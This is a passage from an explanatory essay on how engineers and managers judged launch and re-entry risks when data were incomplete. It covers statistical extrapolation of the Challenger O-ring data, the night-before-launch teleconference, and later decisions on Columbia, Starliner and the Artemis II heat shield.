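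At 53°F the log-odds are 5.085 − 0.1156 × 53 = −1.04, so the odds are about 0.35 and the probability of damage is 0.35 / 1.35, or 0.26. Each degree of cooling multiplies the odds by 1.12. A further 22 degrees of cooling multiplies them by about 12.7, which gives odds of 4.5 and a probability of 0.82 at 31°F. On average, about five of the six primary O-rings would have some damage.

The same fit also gives a 95 per cent confidence interval at each temperature:

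| Temperature (°F) | Probability of damage per O-ring | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| 53 | 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.56 |
| 31 | 0.82 | 0.16 to 0.99 |

At 31°F the interval covers most of the possible range, and small changes to the data also move the estimate. When Simonoff removes the 75°F flight, whose O-rings had blow-by but no erosion, the estimated probability at 31°F rises to 0.96. Removing the two damaged flights at 70°F as well raises it above 0.99. Copying errors can also change the estimate. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares two versions of the data that circulate in statistics software, which give 0.82 and 0.99, and finds that the version giving 0.82 matches the original sources.

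### From damage to disaster

An eroded O-ring can still seal a joint, and the crews of all seven earlier flights with damaged primary O-rings had returned safely. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley therefore thought the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F mattered most. They estimated it as at least 13 per cent, and said that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

The National Academies' calculation shows where a figure of this kind comes from. For hot gas to escape through a joint, it has to erode the primary O-ring, blow past it, erode the backup, and then get past the backup too. The analysts estimated the first three steps from earlier flights:

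- The chance of erosion at 31°F is 0.95 per joint, from a logistic fit, with a 90 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 1.
- Given erosion, the chance of blow-by is 0.29. This comes from 7 cases in 24, after the analysts pooled the field joints with similar seals in the boosters' nozzles.
- Given both, the chance that the backup erodes is also about 0.29, from 2 cases in 7.

The last step, failure of an eroded backup O-ring, had never happened, so the flights gave no direct estimate of its probability. If an eroded backup fails one time in four, the chance of failure is 0.95 × 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.25, or about 2 per cent per joint, and about 11 per cent for six joints. The analysts' 90 per cent interval, which allows for uncertainty in the first three steps, runs from 1 to 12 per cent. They offered these calculations only to illustrate a method.

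For comparison, they put the historical failure rate of mature solid rocket motors at about 1 in 50, or 1 in 25 for a pair. The estimate by Dalal and colleagues would make the cold joints alone about three times as dangerous as all the usual causes of failure in two such motors combined, while the bottom of the National Academies' interval would make them a fairly ordinary part of the risk. Nobody could tell from the flight data alone which was true for Challenger.

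### Other curves that fit

The intervals so far assume that the logistic curve is correct. The curve passes standard tests, but those tests use only flights between 53°F and 81°F. The forecast temperature of 31°F was 22 degrees below that of the coldest flight, and the tested range was only 28 degrees wide.

KIPAC's *O-ring Failure Rates Prior to the Challenger Shuttle Loss*, a tutorial from an astrophysics institute, suggests a more flexible curve that can level off in the cold. An extreme case is a curve with a single step. Below 65°F, 5 of 24 primary O-rings had damage, and above it 4 of 114 did, so the step curve puts the probability of damage at 0.21 for every temperature below 65°F and 0.035 for every temperature above. The flight record is about 1.8 times as probable under this curve as under the best logistic curve. The comparison favours the step curve because the position of the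 step was chosen to fit the data, but nobody could reject it based on the flights. At 31°F it puts the probability of damage at 0.21, compared with 0.82 for the logistic curve.

A more alarming curve could fit the flights exactly as well as the logistic curve does. It could match the logistic curve down to 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight, and then jump to certain damage at 32°F, where water freezes.

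Lavine (1991), in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*, took up this difficulty, and Dalal and Hoadley published a comment in response. Later work has mostly tried to bring in knowledge from outside the data. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the step to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation" and consider logistic regression unsuitable for it. They ask experts to judge how strongly temperature affects the seals, then calculate a separate probability of damage for each strength of effect. A decision-maker can see how the probability depends on the assumed effect, but that assumption has to come from the experts.

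Fygenson's *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks* (2008) distinguishes doubt about which curve is right within the range of the data from doubt about which is right beyond it. Fygenson writes that the second kind "cannot be data driven". He offers a set of curves ordered from optimistic to pessimistic, so that people can choose one that matches their outlook. Xuming He's editorial *Pessimistic Outlook with an Optimistic Outlook* (2008) reports that two of the statisticians who discussed the paper, McCullagh and Bernardo, thought it lacked a critical ingredient, a measure, independent of the curve, of how bad each outcome would be.

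Their objection seems right, at least for a launch. Someone who fears a disaster should give it more weight in the decision, and raising its probability as well would count the same fear twice. Keeping the probability separate from that weight also makes the decision easier, because the possible losses were so unequal. A needless delay would have wasted time and money, while a wrong launch could kill seven people, so a manager could decide to wait without knowing whether the probability of disaster was 5 per cent or 15. He's editorial calls the right decision for Challenger "uncontroversial", although the statisticians still disagreed about how to calculate the probability.

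If cooling never makes the seals work better, damage was at least as likely at 31°F as at 53°F, where the fitted probability was about one in four per O-ring. This conclusion is fairly safe and does not depend on a particular curve for extrapolating to 31°F. The assumption about cooling comes from knowledge of rubber, and the engineers had tested it.

### Tests on cold rubber

In January 1985, a year before the accident, flight 51-C launched after an exceptionally cold spell with its O-rings at about 53°F. Engineers who took the boosters apart found that hot gas had blown past two primary O-rings and blackened the grease behind them. Arnie Thompson, a Thiokol engineer, then tested how quickly an O-ring could spring back. *Representation and Misrepresentation*, by Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (Online Ethics Center), describes how he squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates by 0.040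 inches, brought everything to a chosen temperature, and moved the plates apart by 0.030 inches, somewhat more slowly than the joint opens in flight.

At 100°F the O-ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. The gap in a real joint opened fully in 0.6 seconds.

This was good evidence that cooling greatly slowed the seal, but it could not show the temperature at which a joint would fail. Thompson's test left out the gas pressure that normally helped push the O-ring into place. If the O-ring had depended on springiness alone, the results at 75°F would imply serious leaks on warm days, but most warm-day flights had no damage. The engineers could not tell whether gas pressure would push the O-ring into place in time at 31°F.

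Thiokol also tested O-rings by blowing cold gas at them at 75°F and 30°F, and found no leaks. Its managers took this as evidence that the joint would seal at 30°F. But Boisjoly explains that the O-rings sat in a solid block of metal, which could not bend open as the joint did, so the test left out the movement that made the cold dangerous.

Thiokol had also fired four full-size motors on the ground with their O-rings at 47°F to 52°F, without blow-by. Robison and colleagues argue that these firings strained the joints more than a launch would. But workers had repaired holes in the putty beforehand, which they did not do for flights. The tests were only moderately good evidence about a flight at 50°F, and their O-rings were still about 20 degrees warmer than those at the launch.

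After the accident, the Presidential Commission ran the kind of test that had been missing, using small rigs that reproduced both the opening gap and the rising pressure. The result depended on how tightly the joint squeezed the O-ring. With a starting gap of 0.020 inches, the O-ring usually sealed even at 25°F. With a starting gap of 0.004 inches, the average for the joint that failed on Challenger, it did not seal at 25°F, was unreliable between 40°F and 50°F, and sealed consistently without blow-by only at 55°F. The rigs could not reproduce the uneven tightness around a real joint, but the results suggest that temperature alone would not have been enough to predict which joint would fail.

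Investigators estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28°F, cold enough that two further dangers may have become important. In one test at 20°F, putty held the gas back for 1.9 seconds, compared with about half a second at 75°F. Challenger had also stood on the launch pad through about seven inches of rain, and water in the joint could have frozen and lifted the backup O-ring out of position. In some tests with ice, the O-ring failed to seal, a problem that data from the warmer flights could not have revealed.

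The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, gave a much simpler demonstration at a hearing in February 1986. He bent a piece of O-ring in a clamp and put it in a glass of ice water, which was close to the temperature forecast for the launch. When he took it out, Teitel writes, it kept its bent shape. The audience could see that cold rubber does not spring back quickly. The demonstration supported the engineers' explanation, but it did not show how likely a leak had been, because it did not include a moving joint or gas pressure.

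### Tufte's criticism of the engineers

Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts for much of what happened. In his 1997 book *Visual Explanations*, he noted that none of the 13 charts they prepared showed temperature and O-ring damage together for all the flights. One chart compared blow-by on just two flights, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F, which let opponents reply that blow-by happened in warm weather too. Tufte drew a scatterplot of damage against temperature for every flight. He wrote that if the engineers had shown it, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

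Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn the plot. Boisjoly asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 but received none. Air temperatures would have been a poor substitute, because the rubber warms and cools slowly. On flight 51-C the air had reached the mid-60s while the O-rings were still at about 53°F, so a plot of air temperatures would have made the most worrying flight look fairly ordinary. They also accuse Tufte of mixing air and O-ring temperatures on one axis. The Presidential Commission's table, however, gives calculated joint temperatures for all the damaged flights, accurate to about 5 degrees.

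They also disagree with Tufte about what to measure. His scale combined several kinds of damage, mainly erosion, but the engineers were more afraid that a stiff O-ring would not seal at all, since eroded O-rings had often sealed and held. They therefore compared the grease behind the O-rings, where black soot showed that hot gas had got through. On 51-C the grease was black over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints, while on 61-A the sooted grease was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. In their view, the warm flight supported the case against launching, because it showed that the joint could leak even in good conditions, and the comparison with 51-C showed that it leaked much more in the cold.

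Tufte is right that the undamaged flights were powerful evidence and that a reader of the charts would have struggled to find a trend. His claim about what the scatterplot would have achieved is weaker, because someone determined to launch could still have pointed to the damage at 75°F or the empty space between 31°F and 53°F. Robison and colleagues, one of whom had been in the room, have good grounds for saying that the engineers lacked the data. They accept that two flights are a weak basis for a general rule, but the engineers' main argument was that Challenger would be flying far outside their experience, with a joint that had already leaked for reasons they did not fully understand.

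### What was known that evening

The engineers recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least at 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. Even that was not a comfortable limit, given the soot on flight 51-C. They could not say how likely a disaster was at 31°F, and later statisticians with better data and more time have not agreed on a number. But every relevant physical test showed that the seals responded more slowly as they cooled, and no test had shown a joint sealing near 30°F while its gap opened.

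Thiokol's managers described the temperature data as "not conclusive" when they reversed the recommendation during a teleconference with NASA. That was a fair description of the statistics, but it also meant that the data could not support a claim that the joint would work. Even on a generous reading of the ground tests, the joint was validated only down to about 50°F, and an estimate that it would probably hold could not extend that range to 31°F.

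## How the Challenger launch was approved

For four years, NASA and Thiokol had kept flying despite O-ring damage and had recorded reasons why it was acceptable. When Thiokol's engineers asked NASA to wait for warmer weather, they were asking managers to treat such damage as a reason not to fly.

### How erosion became acceptable

The joint's designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings. They also expected the joint to close under pressure, but a test in 1977 showed that it opened. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design did not change. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody reported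 this at the top-level review before the next flight.

In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning a single failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required such systems to survive one failure, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Many managers still believed the backup would work unless the parts fit unusually badly.

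After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more O-rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. On that basis, NASA approved the next flight and accepted erosion up to a set depth, although the design allowed none.

The calculation failed in April 1985, when gas eroded 0.171 inches of the primary O-ring in a nozzle joint on flight 51-B. The ring never sealed, and gas eroded the backup too. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, imposed a "launch constraint", which required his project to address the problem before every flight, but he then waived it for each of the next six flights. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that the failure also cast doubt on the erosion estimates for the field joints. Mulloy answered that technicians had checked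 that nozzle joint at too low a pressure, so putty could have hidden an O-ring that was never able to seal. That was plausible, but it meant that the maximum of 0.090 inches applied only to rings that sealed, and the engineers feared that cold weather would prevent a ring from sealing.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to stop tracking erosion as an open problem, although nobody had fixed it. The Commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had proposed this, why he had done so, and he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system then listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it was why the launch constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review.

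### Feynman on the "safety factor of three"

On the night before the launch, Thiokol's managers argued that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as on flight 51-C and still seal. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman objected to officials calling this a safety factor of three. He compared the O-ring to a new bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and had no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

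Aircraft rules make the same distinction: an engineer cannot excuse harmful damage at limit load by showing that the part would have survived more.

The size of the claimed factor also depended on which erosion figure people chose:

| Who used the comparison | Depth at which a ring still sealed (inches) | Erosion (inches) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews in 1984, using the worst predicted erosion | 0.095 | 0.090 | 1.06 |
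| Mulloy to the Commission, using the worst seen in a field joint | 0.125 | 0.053 | 2.4 |
| Thiokol's managers before the launch, using flight 51-C | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.3 |

The two larger ratios compare the test result with damage that had already happened, which does not set an upper limit on damage in the next flight. The prediction of 0.090 inches was meant to be an upper limit, but Feynman found that it came from a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some of those data points were twice as high as the curve.

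Engineers can set a sound safety margin for material that erodes only if they know what controls the rate of loss. They can do this for rocket nozzle linings, which are designed to burn away and are made thick enough to last. But the erosion of the shuttle's O-rings varied from flight to flight and joint to joint for reasons nobody fully understood.

Feynman saw standards slipping in the same way on the shuttle's main engines. NASA originally required sample engines to run without failure for twice the time being certified. For one set of turbine blades, it eventually set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Officials defended this limit by counting only a broken blade as a failure.

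He also reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle differed widely. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean expecting one loss in about 300 years of daily launches. The 24 safe flights before Challenger could not show which estimate was right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 there is a 79 per cent chance of 24 flights without a loss. But the burnt seals and cracked blades fitted the engineers' estimate much better. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

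### The written temperature limits

NASA had launch commit criteria, a list of conditions that had to hold before a shuttle could launch. The Commission is often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, and witnesses in the Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) described these criteria and several other temperature limits:

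| What the limit applied to | Range (°F) |
|---|---|
| Outside air at launch | 31 or above |
| Average temperature of the booster's solid fuel | 40 to 90 |
| Surroundings that the booster had to withstand | 31 to 99 |
| O-ring rubber, as a material | −30 to 500 |
| Booster joints | No limit |

The launch commit criteria even included a minimum temperature for the batteries used in recovering the boosters from the sea.

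None of these limits could substitute for a limit on the joints. The solid fuel was so massive that it hardly cooled overnight. In an illustration Mulloy gave the Rogers Commission, the air is at 36°F, a joint at 27°F and the fuel at 57°F, so the motor is well within its fuel limit even though a joint is below freezing. The rubber's limits applied to the material and did not show that an O-ring could stay in contact with a joint as it opened. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said the company had relied on the rubber's specification and had never tested a joint below 47°F. Mulloy said the coldest motor firing was at 40°F.

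When Ride suggested that NASA did not have the data to know whether the joint needed a temperature limit, or what the limit should be, Mulloy agreed. The lack of a limit was therefore no evidence that the joint was safe at every temperature, but it made the engineers' request look like a last-minute attempt to change the rules.

### The teleconference

At 8:45 p.m. on 27 January, about 30 people at Thiokol's plant in Utah, at Marshall in Alabama and at the launch site in Florida joined a conference call. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, and Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, but that he knew conditions were moving "away from goodness".

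Mulloy then asked for Kilminster's view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the advice of his engineers. Mulloy challenged their reasoning, pointing out that hot gas had also got past O-rings at 75°F, and that the joints had had this problem since the shuttle's second flight and NASA had accepted it. He objected to creating a new launch criterion the night before a launch, and said that with a limit of 53°F NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

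Mulloy had some grounds for questioning the 53°F figure, which was simply the lowest temperature in the flight record. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, could see why NASA might dispute it. But he could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, since he doubted that the whole motor was qualified even to that temperature. The group never seriously discussed a compromise between 40°F and 53°F, though one would still have stopped the launch.

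Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnie Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly held up photographs of the soot, but both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

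When Thiokol came back on the line, Kilminster read out its new reasoning, which was that the temperature data were inconclusive, the O-rings could stand three times the erosion seen on flight 51-C, and the backup ring would seal if the primary did not. The last point assumed that gas would reach the backup before the joint opened too far for it to seal, but the engineers' main worry was that the cold would delay sealing until after that. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

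### Who had to prove what

Thiokol's managers normally had to convince Marshall that their boosters were ready to fly. Lund told the Presidential Commission that they ended up looking that evening for a way to prove the boosters would not work. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Boisjoly had the same impression. Mulloy denied that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, and said he would question any recommendation based on engineering data, whether it favored launching or not.

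Questioning every recommendation is reasonable, but a launch review also needs a rule for when neither side can prove its case. Suppose NASA will accept a joint that leaks on no more than 1 launch in 100, and engineers have tested it in the cold five times without a leak. With 95 per cent confidence, those tests rule out only leak rates above about 45 per cent. They can't show whether the joint meets the standard, so the launch waits if managers have to prove that it does and goes ahead if engineers have to prove that it doesn't. The burden of proof matters most when there are few data. At the same confidence level, 299 tests without a leak would show that the joint meets the standard, and the launch would go ahead under either rule.

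The burden of proof also affects who has a reason to collect more data. Managers will want someone to run a missing test if its absence delays the launch. If its absence weakens only the objectors' case, the objectors have to find the time and equipment themselves. Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying to get more data on the springiness of cold O-rings since October.

Feynman pointed out at the hearings that Boisjoly could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them on Challenger did not. Proving absolute safety is also impossible, so a rule that required it would ground every rocket. A more practical rule is that engineers can rely on the test record within validated conditions, but anyone who wants to go outside them must provide new evidence. Thiokol's first recommendation was right by that rule.

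Something similar happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad, though the ice did not cause the accident. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because nobody had launched with so much ice around. NASA's managers did not take this as an objection, since Rockwell had not asked them to stop the launch. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but also thought that NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

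### What senior officials did not know

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to tell the shuttle programme's leaders about Thiokol's concerns, although a colleague had suggested early that evening that he do so. At about 11:30 pm, he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager. Mulloy warned Aldrich that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of space flight at headquarters all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. They also had not known about the launch constraint or its six waivers.

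Mulloy explained that the dispute belonged at his level and that Thiokol had resolved it. Because no launch criterion set a minimum temperature for the joints, he saw no need for a waiver to launch with them cold. A waiver request might have brought the dispute to Aldrich's attention.

The launch director said after the accident that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. His statement may reflect hindsight, but the Presidential Commission also thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

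### Vaughan's account and the Commission's

The Commission blamed a flawed process. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers knew or should have known the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

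In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that decisions which looked reckless to outsiders were normal to people inside NASA. As engineers and managers analysed the damage and flights kept coming back safely, they gradually accepted more erosion, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Feynman had compared it to Russian roulette, but Vaughan rejected the idea that managers knowingly gambled with lives and replied that nobody involved thought they were playing that game. On her account, people could largely follow the rules and still reach a disastrous decision because their standard of what was acceptable had shifted.

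These accounts disagree about how much difference better reporting would have made. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued. That supports Vaughan, since headquarters had much of the information and accepted the same reasoning.

Other evidence supports the Commission. Boisjoly, in *Pre-Disaster Background*, writes that after the cold flight in January 1985, NASA managers made him soften his statement about temperature as it went up through the review boards. An 18-page analysis that included temperature had shrunk to a single page that omitted temperature by the time it reached headquarters. Thiokol's managers also kept the first tests on cold O-rings from NASA for about three months because they considered them too sensitive. Marshall did not report launch constraints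 to Aldrich's level, although NASA's rules required it to.

Vaughan's account seems the better explanation of the years before the launch, when many of the engineers also accepted erosion. It explains less about the last evening. No shuttle had flown with joints that cold, so nobody could have grown used to such cold, and the engineers who knew the seals best recognized the danger and objected.

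## Later decisions to fly: Columbia, Starliner and Artemis II

Since Challenger, NASA has several times had to decide whether to bring astronauts home in a spacecraft with a known problem that its tests did not fully cover. In 2003 its managers let the shuttle Columbia re-enter the atmosphere after debris had hit its wing, and the crew died. In 2024 they refused to let two astronauts return in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which then landed safely without them. In 2026 they sent four people around the Moon behind a type of heat shield that was damaged on its previous flight, and the new shield worked well. The evidence behind these decisions supports a different assessment from their outcomes alone, which make the first look wrong, the second overcautious and the third right.

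### Columbia and the Crater model

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Shuttles had lost foam on most flights and returned safely, so managers had come to see foam strikes as damage to repair after landing, another case of the normalization of deviance. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and had about two weeks to work out whether the wing could survive re-entry.

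Their main tool was Crater, a formula that uses the size, density, speed and angle of debris to predict how deeply it will gouge the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had fitted the formula to tests with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches and normally used it for small pieces of ice. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), the foam had a volume of about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest test projectile. During the flight, the engineers had estimated that it could be as much as 640 times as large.

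For some cases, Crater predicted that the foam would go right through the tiles. The engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated the damage in its calibration tests, and because it ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. But both the prediction and the assumption that it was too high were extrapolations. The tests used debris the size of a finger, and nobody knew whether Crater would also overestimate the damage from a block the size of a small suitcase.

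Crater also didn't apply to the wing's leading edge, which had carbon panels instead of tiles. The engineers used data on ice strikes there, which suggested that ice hitting a panel at more than 15 degrees would penetrate it. Foam is lighter than ice, so they judged that the panels could withstand foam at up to 21 degrees. Some of them were uncomfortable with that judgment.

The engineers asked for photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the request because nobody had shown that the pictures were necessary. As on the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers had to prove there was a danger, and this time they needed the pictures to do it. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The foam had hit the leading edge of the wing. In July, investigators fired a similar block at a carbon panel at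 about 530 miles per hour, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

### Starliner's thrusters

Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. During the approach, five of the 28 small thrusters on its service module failed, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule. Flight controllers got four of the five working again, and the capsule docked. To get home, the capsule would need the same thrusters to back away from the station and to keep it pointing the right way while larger engines slowed it down.

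Engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground in New Mexico, reproducing the heat of flight. A Teflon seal inside it swelled and partly blocked the flow of propellant. But most of the thrusters on the docked capsule performed almost normally when controllers briefly fired them, which the ground result did not fully explain. These firings were also much less demanding than the journey home, so nobody could confidently predict how many thrusters might fail on the way.

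Boeing believed that its tests and analysis supported a safe return with the crew. NASA's managers thought the predictions were too uncertain, and on 24 August they decided to bring the capsule back empty. They did not need to show that the thrusters would fail. They also had a good alternative, because the astronauts could stay on the station and return in a SpaceX capsule, which they did in March 2025. Starliner landed safely in New Mexico in September 2024, but one safe landing was too little evidence to show that Boeing had been right.

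NASA's later criticism was mostly about how the crew came to be on Starliner. In February 2026 it classified the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category, after long being reluctant to criticize itself or Boeing, according to Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). Investigators blamed gaps in the testing that had qualified the capsule, hardware failures and poor decisions by leaders. NASA had launched the crew on weaker evidence than it later required for bringing them home. Thrusters had already failed on an uncrewed flight in 2022, and NASA and Boeing put people on the next one without fully establishing why.

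### Why Artemis I's heat shield cracked

Orion is the capsule NASA built to take astronauts to the Moon and back. Its heat shield has 186 blocks of a material called Avcoat, each about 1.5 inches thick. *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) describes Avcoat as an epoxy resin with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. When the resin gets hot, it breaks down into gas and char. The gas carries heat away as it escapes through the char, and the char gradually wears off.

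The Apollo capsules also used Avcoat, but workers packed it into a honeycomb with more than 360,000 cells, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. Solid blocks were easier to make. NASA also had technical reasons for the change, because a honeycomb shield it built for a 2014 test flight had cracked along its seams and was weaker than expected, Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*. But the new structure made Apollo's record less useful as evidence about Orion. OceanGate's scale models likewise became less useful as evidence about Titan when the company changed how it made the hull.

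The uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned on 11 December 2022 with 103 places where pieces of char had broken off, some of them more than an inch deep. The cabin had stayed comfortable and a crew would have survived, but NASA's models had not predicted the damage. The public first saw how bad the damage was in May 2024, when NASA's inspector general published close-up photographs in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit*. The report also described unexpected melting in the bolts that had joined the capsule to the rest of the spacecraft. NASA slightly redesigned the bolts for the next flight and added insulation around them.

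NASA traced the lost char to the capsule's skip entry, in which Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose out of it and then descended to land. This lets the capsule travel further and land more precisely. Heating eased between the two dips, but the Avcoat was still hot and kept producing gas. The porous char that should have let the gas escape formed too slowly, so pressure built up inside the blocks until they cracked.

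Before the flight, engineers had tested Avcoat for a skip entry, but at much higher heating rates than the capsule experienced. In those tests, porous char formed quickly and let the gas out, so the samples behaved as expected. The higher heating rates had made this kind of failure less likely in the tests than in flight. According to *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026), a 2019 test had hinted at the problem, but the result was ambiguous and nobody treated it as a serious warning.

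The best clue to the cause came from the damaged shield. About 6 per cent of its surface happened to be permeable to gas, and none of that part cracked. The permeable areas had been through the same flight as the rest, so the comparison was close to a controlled experiment. Engineers then tested a block with a permeable upper half and an impermeable lower half in an arc jet, a machine that blasts samples with electrically heated gas, and the result helped to confirm the explanation. In all, they ran 121 heating tests and cut about 200 samples from the shield. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, reviewed the work for three months and agreed about the cause.

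Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, blamed an accumulation of small mistakes and changes. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) reports that he mentioned changes in Avcoat's formula, the shape of the blocks, and the loss since Apollo of knowledge about how to make the material.

### The flight rationale for Artemis II

The Artemis II capsule already had its heat shield by the time NASA understood the problem, and that shield was even less permeable than the old one. According to *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna, 2026), NASA had reduced the permeability to make the bonds between the shield and the capsule easier to test, before anyone realized that permeability mattered.

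A new shield would have delayed the mission by a year or more. NASA considered flying the crew only in low Earth orbit, from which re-entry is gentler, or sending a second uncrewed capsule around the Moon. It also considered using the capsule intended for Artemis III, which would have a permeable shield. Kshatriya told Berger that this would have required too many modifications, because the Artemis III capsule had docking equipment that engineers could not fit to the Artemis II capsule.

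In December 2024, NASA (2024) announced that it would keep the shield and change the capsule's return path. The new path was steeper, with only a slight rise in the middle, which flight controllers called a "loft".

| | Artemis I | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest range after entering the atmosphere (nautical miles) | 4,800 | 1,775 |
| Time under significant heating (minutes) | 14 | 8 |
| Permeable share of the heat shield | about 6 per cent | none |

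The heating times come from Berger. Marín gives 20 and 13 minutes, so the two may be counting different parts of the descent. The heating would be much the same as on Artemis I for the first two and a half minutes, then somewhat more intense for a couple of minutes, and it would end sooner. In effect, NASA was moving the flight towards the strong, continuous heating under which Avcoat had done well in ground tests. But the shorter range gave the capsule less scope to avoid bad weather at the landing site, and Kshatriya said the restriction removed about half of each launch window.

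Engineers wrote a program called the Crack Indication Tool to predict what would happen on the new path. It calculates how the Avcoat chars and produces gas, and indicates when cracks should begin. The engineers compared its predictions with laboratory tests. The tool also reproduced the conditions that led to cracking on Artemis I.

They then considered what would happen if they were wrong. The Avcoat covers a thick composite base, and inside that is a titanium frame that carries the capsule's loads. The engineers exposed samples of the bare base to intense heat for between 10 seconds and 10 minutes. They expected 8 minutes of heating in flight. They concluded from the results that even if large pieces of the shield came off, the structure would hold, the crew would survive and the capsule would float. If the shield behaved no worse than it had on Artemis I, the base would also stay well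 below its limit of 500°F, since it had reached 160°F on that flight.

These tests were the most convincing part of the flight rationale because they did not depend on anyone predicting the cracks correctly. Thiokol's managers had no such evidence for the backup O-ring they relied on. NASA's argument was weaker because a heated sample is simpler than a capsule with a hole in its shield. NASA partly addressed this by testing models of damaged shields in hypersonic wind tunnels. Nobody had designed the base as a backup, however. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, told Wattles it was lucky that the base was there, and described the overall risk as moderate.

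### Camarda's objections

Charles Camarda, the best-known critic of the plan, worked on heat protection at NASA for two decades and flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia accident. Gioino (2026), in *‘It’s 13 minutes of things that have to go right’*, reports that he compared the plan to Russian roulette, as Feynman had done with the O-rings.

His main technical objection was about how cracks grow. A small crack might release only a flake of char, but one that spreads could remove much of a block. The Crack Indication Tool estimated when cracks would start but did not calculate the stresses that drive them or how far they would spread. Camarda's *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* calls the tool "woefully inadequate". Zimmerman, in *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*, quotes him comparing it to Crater.

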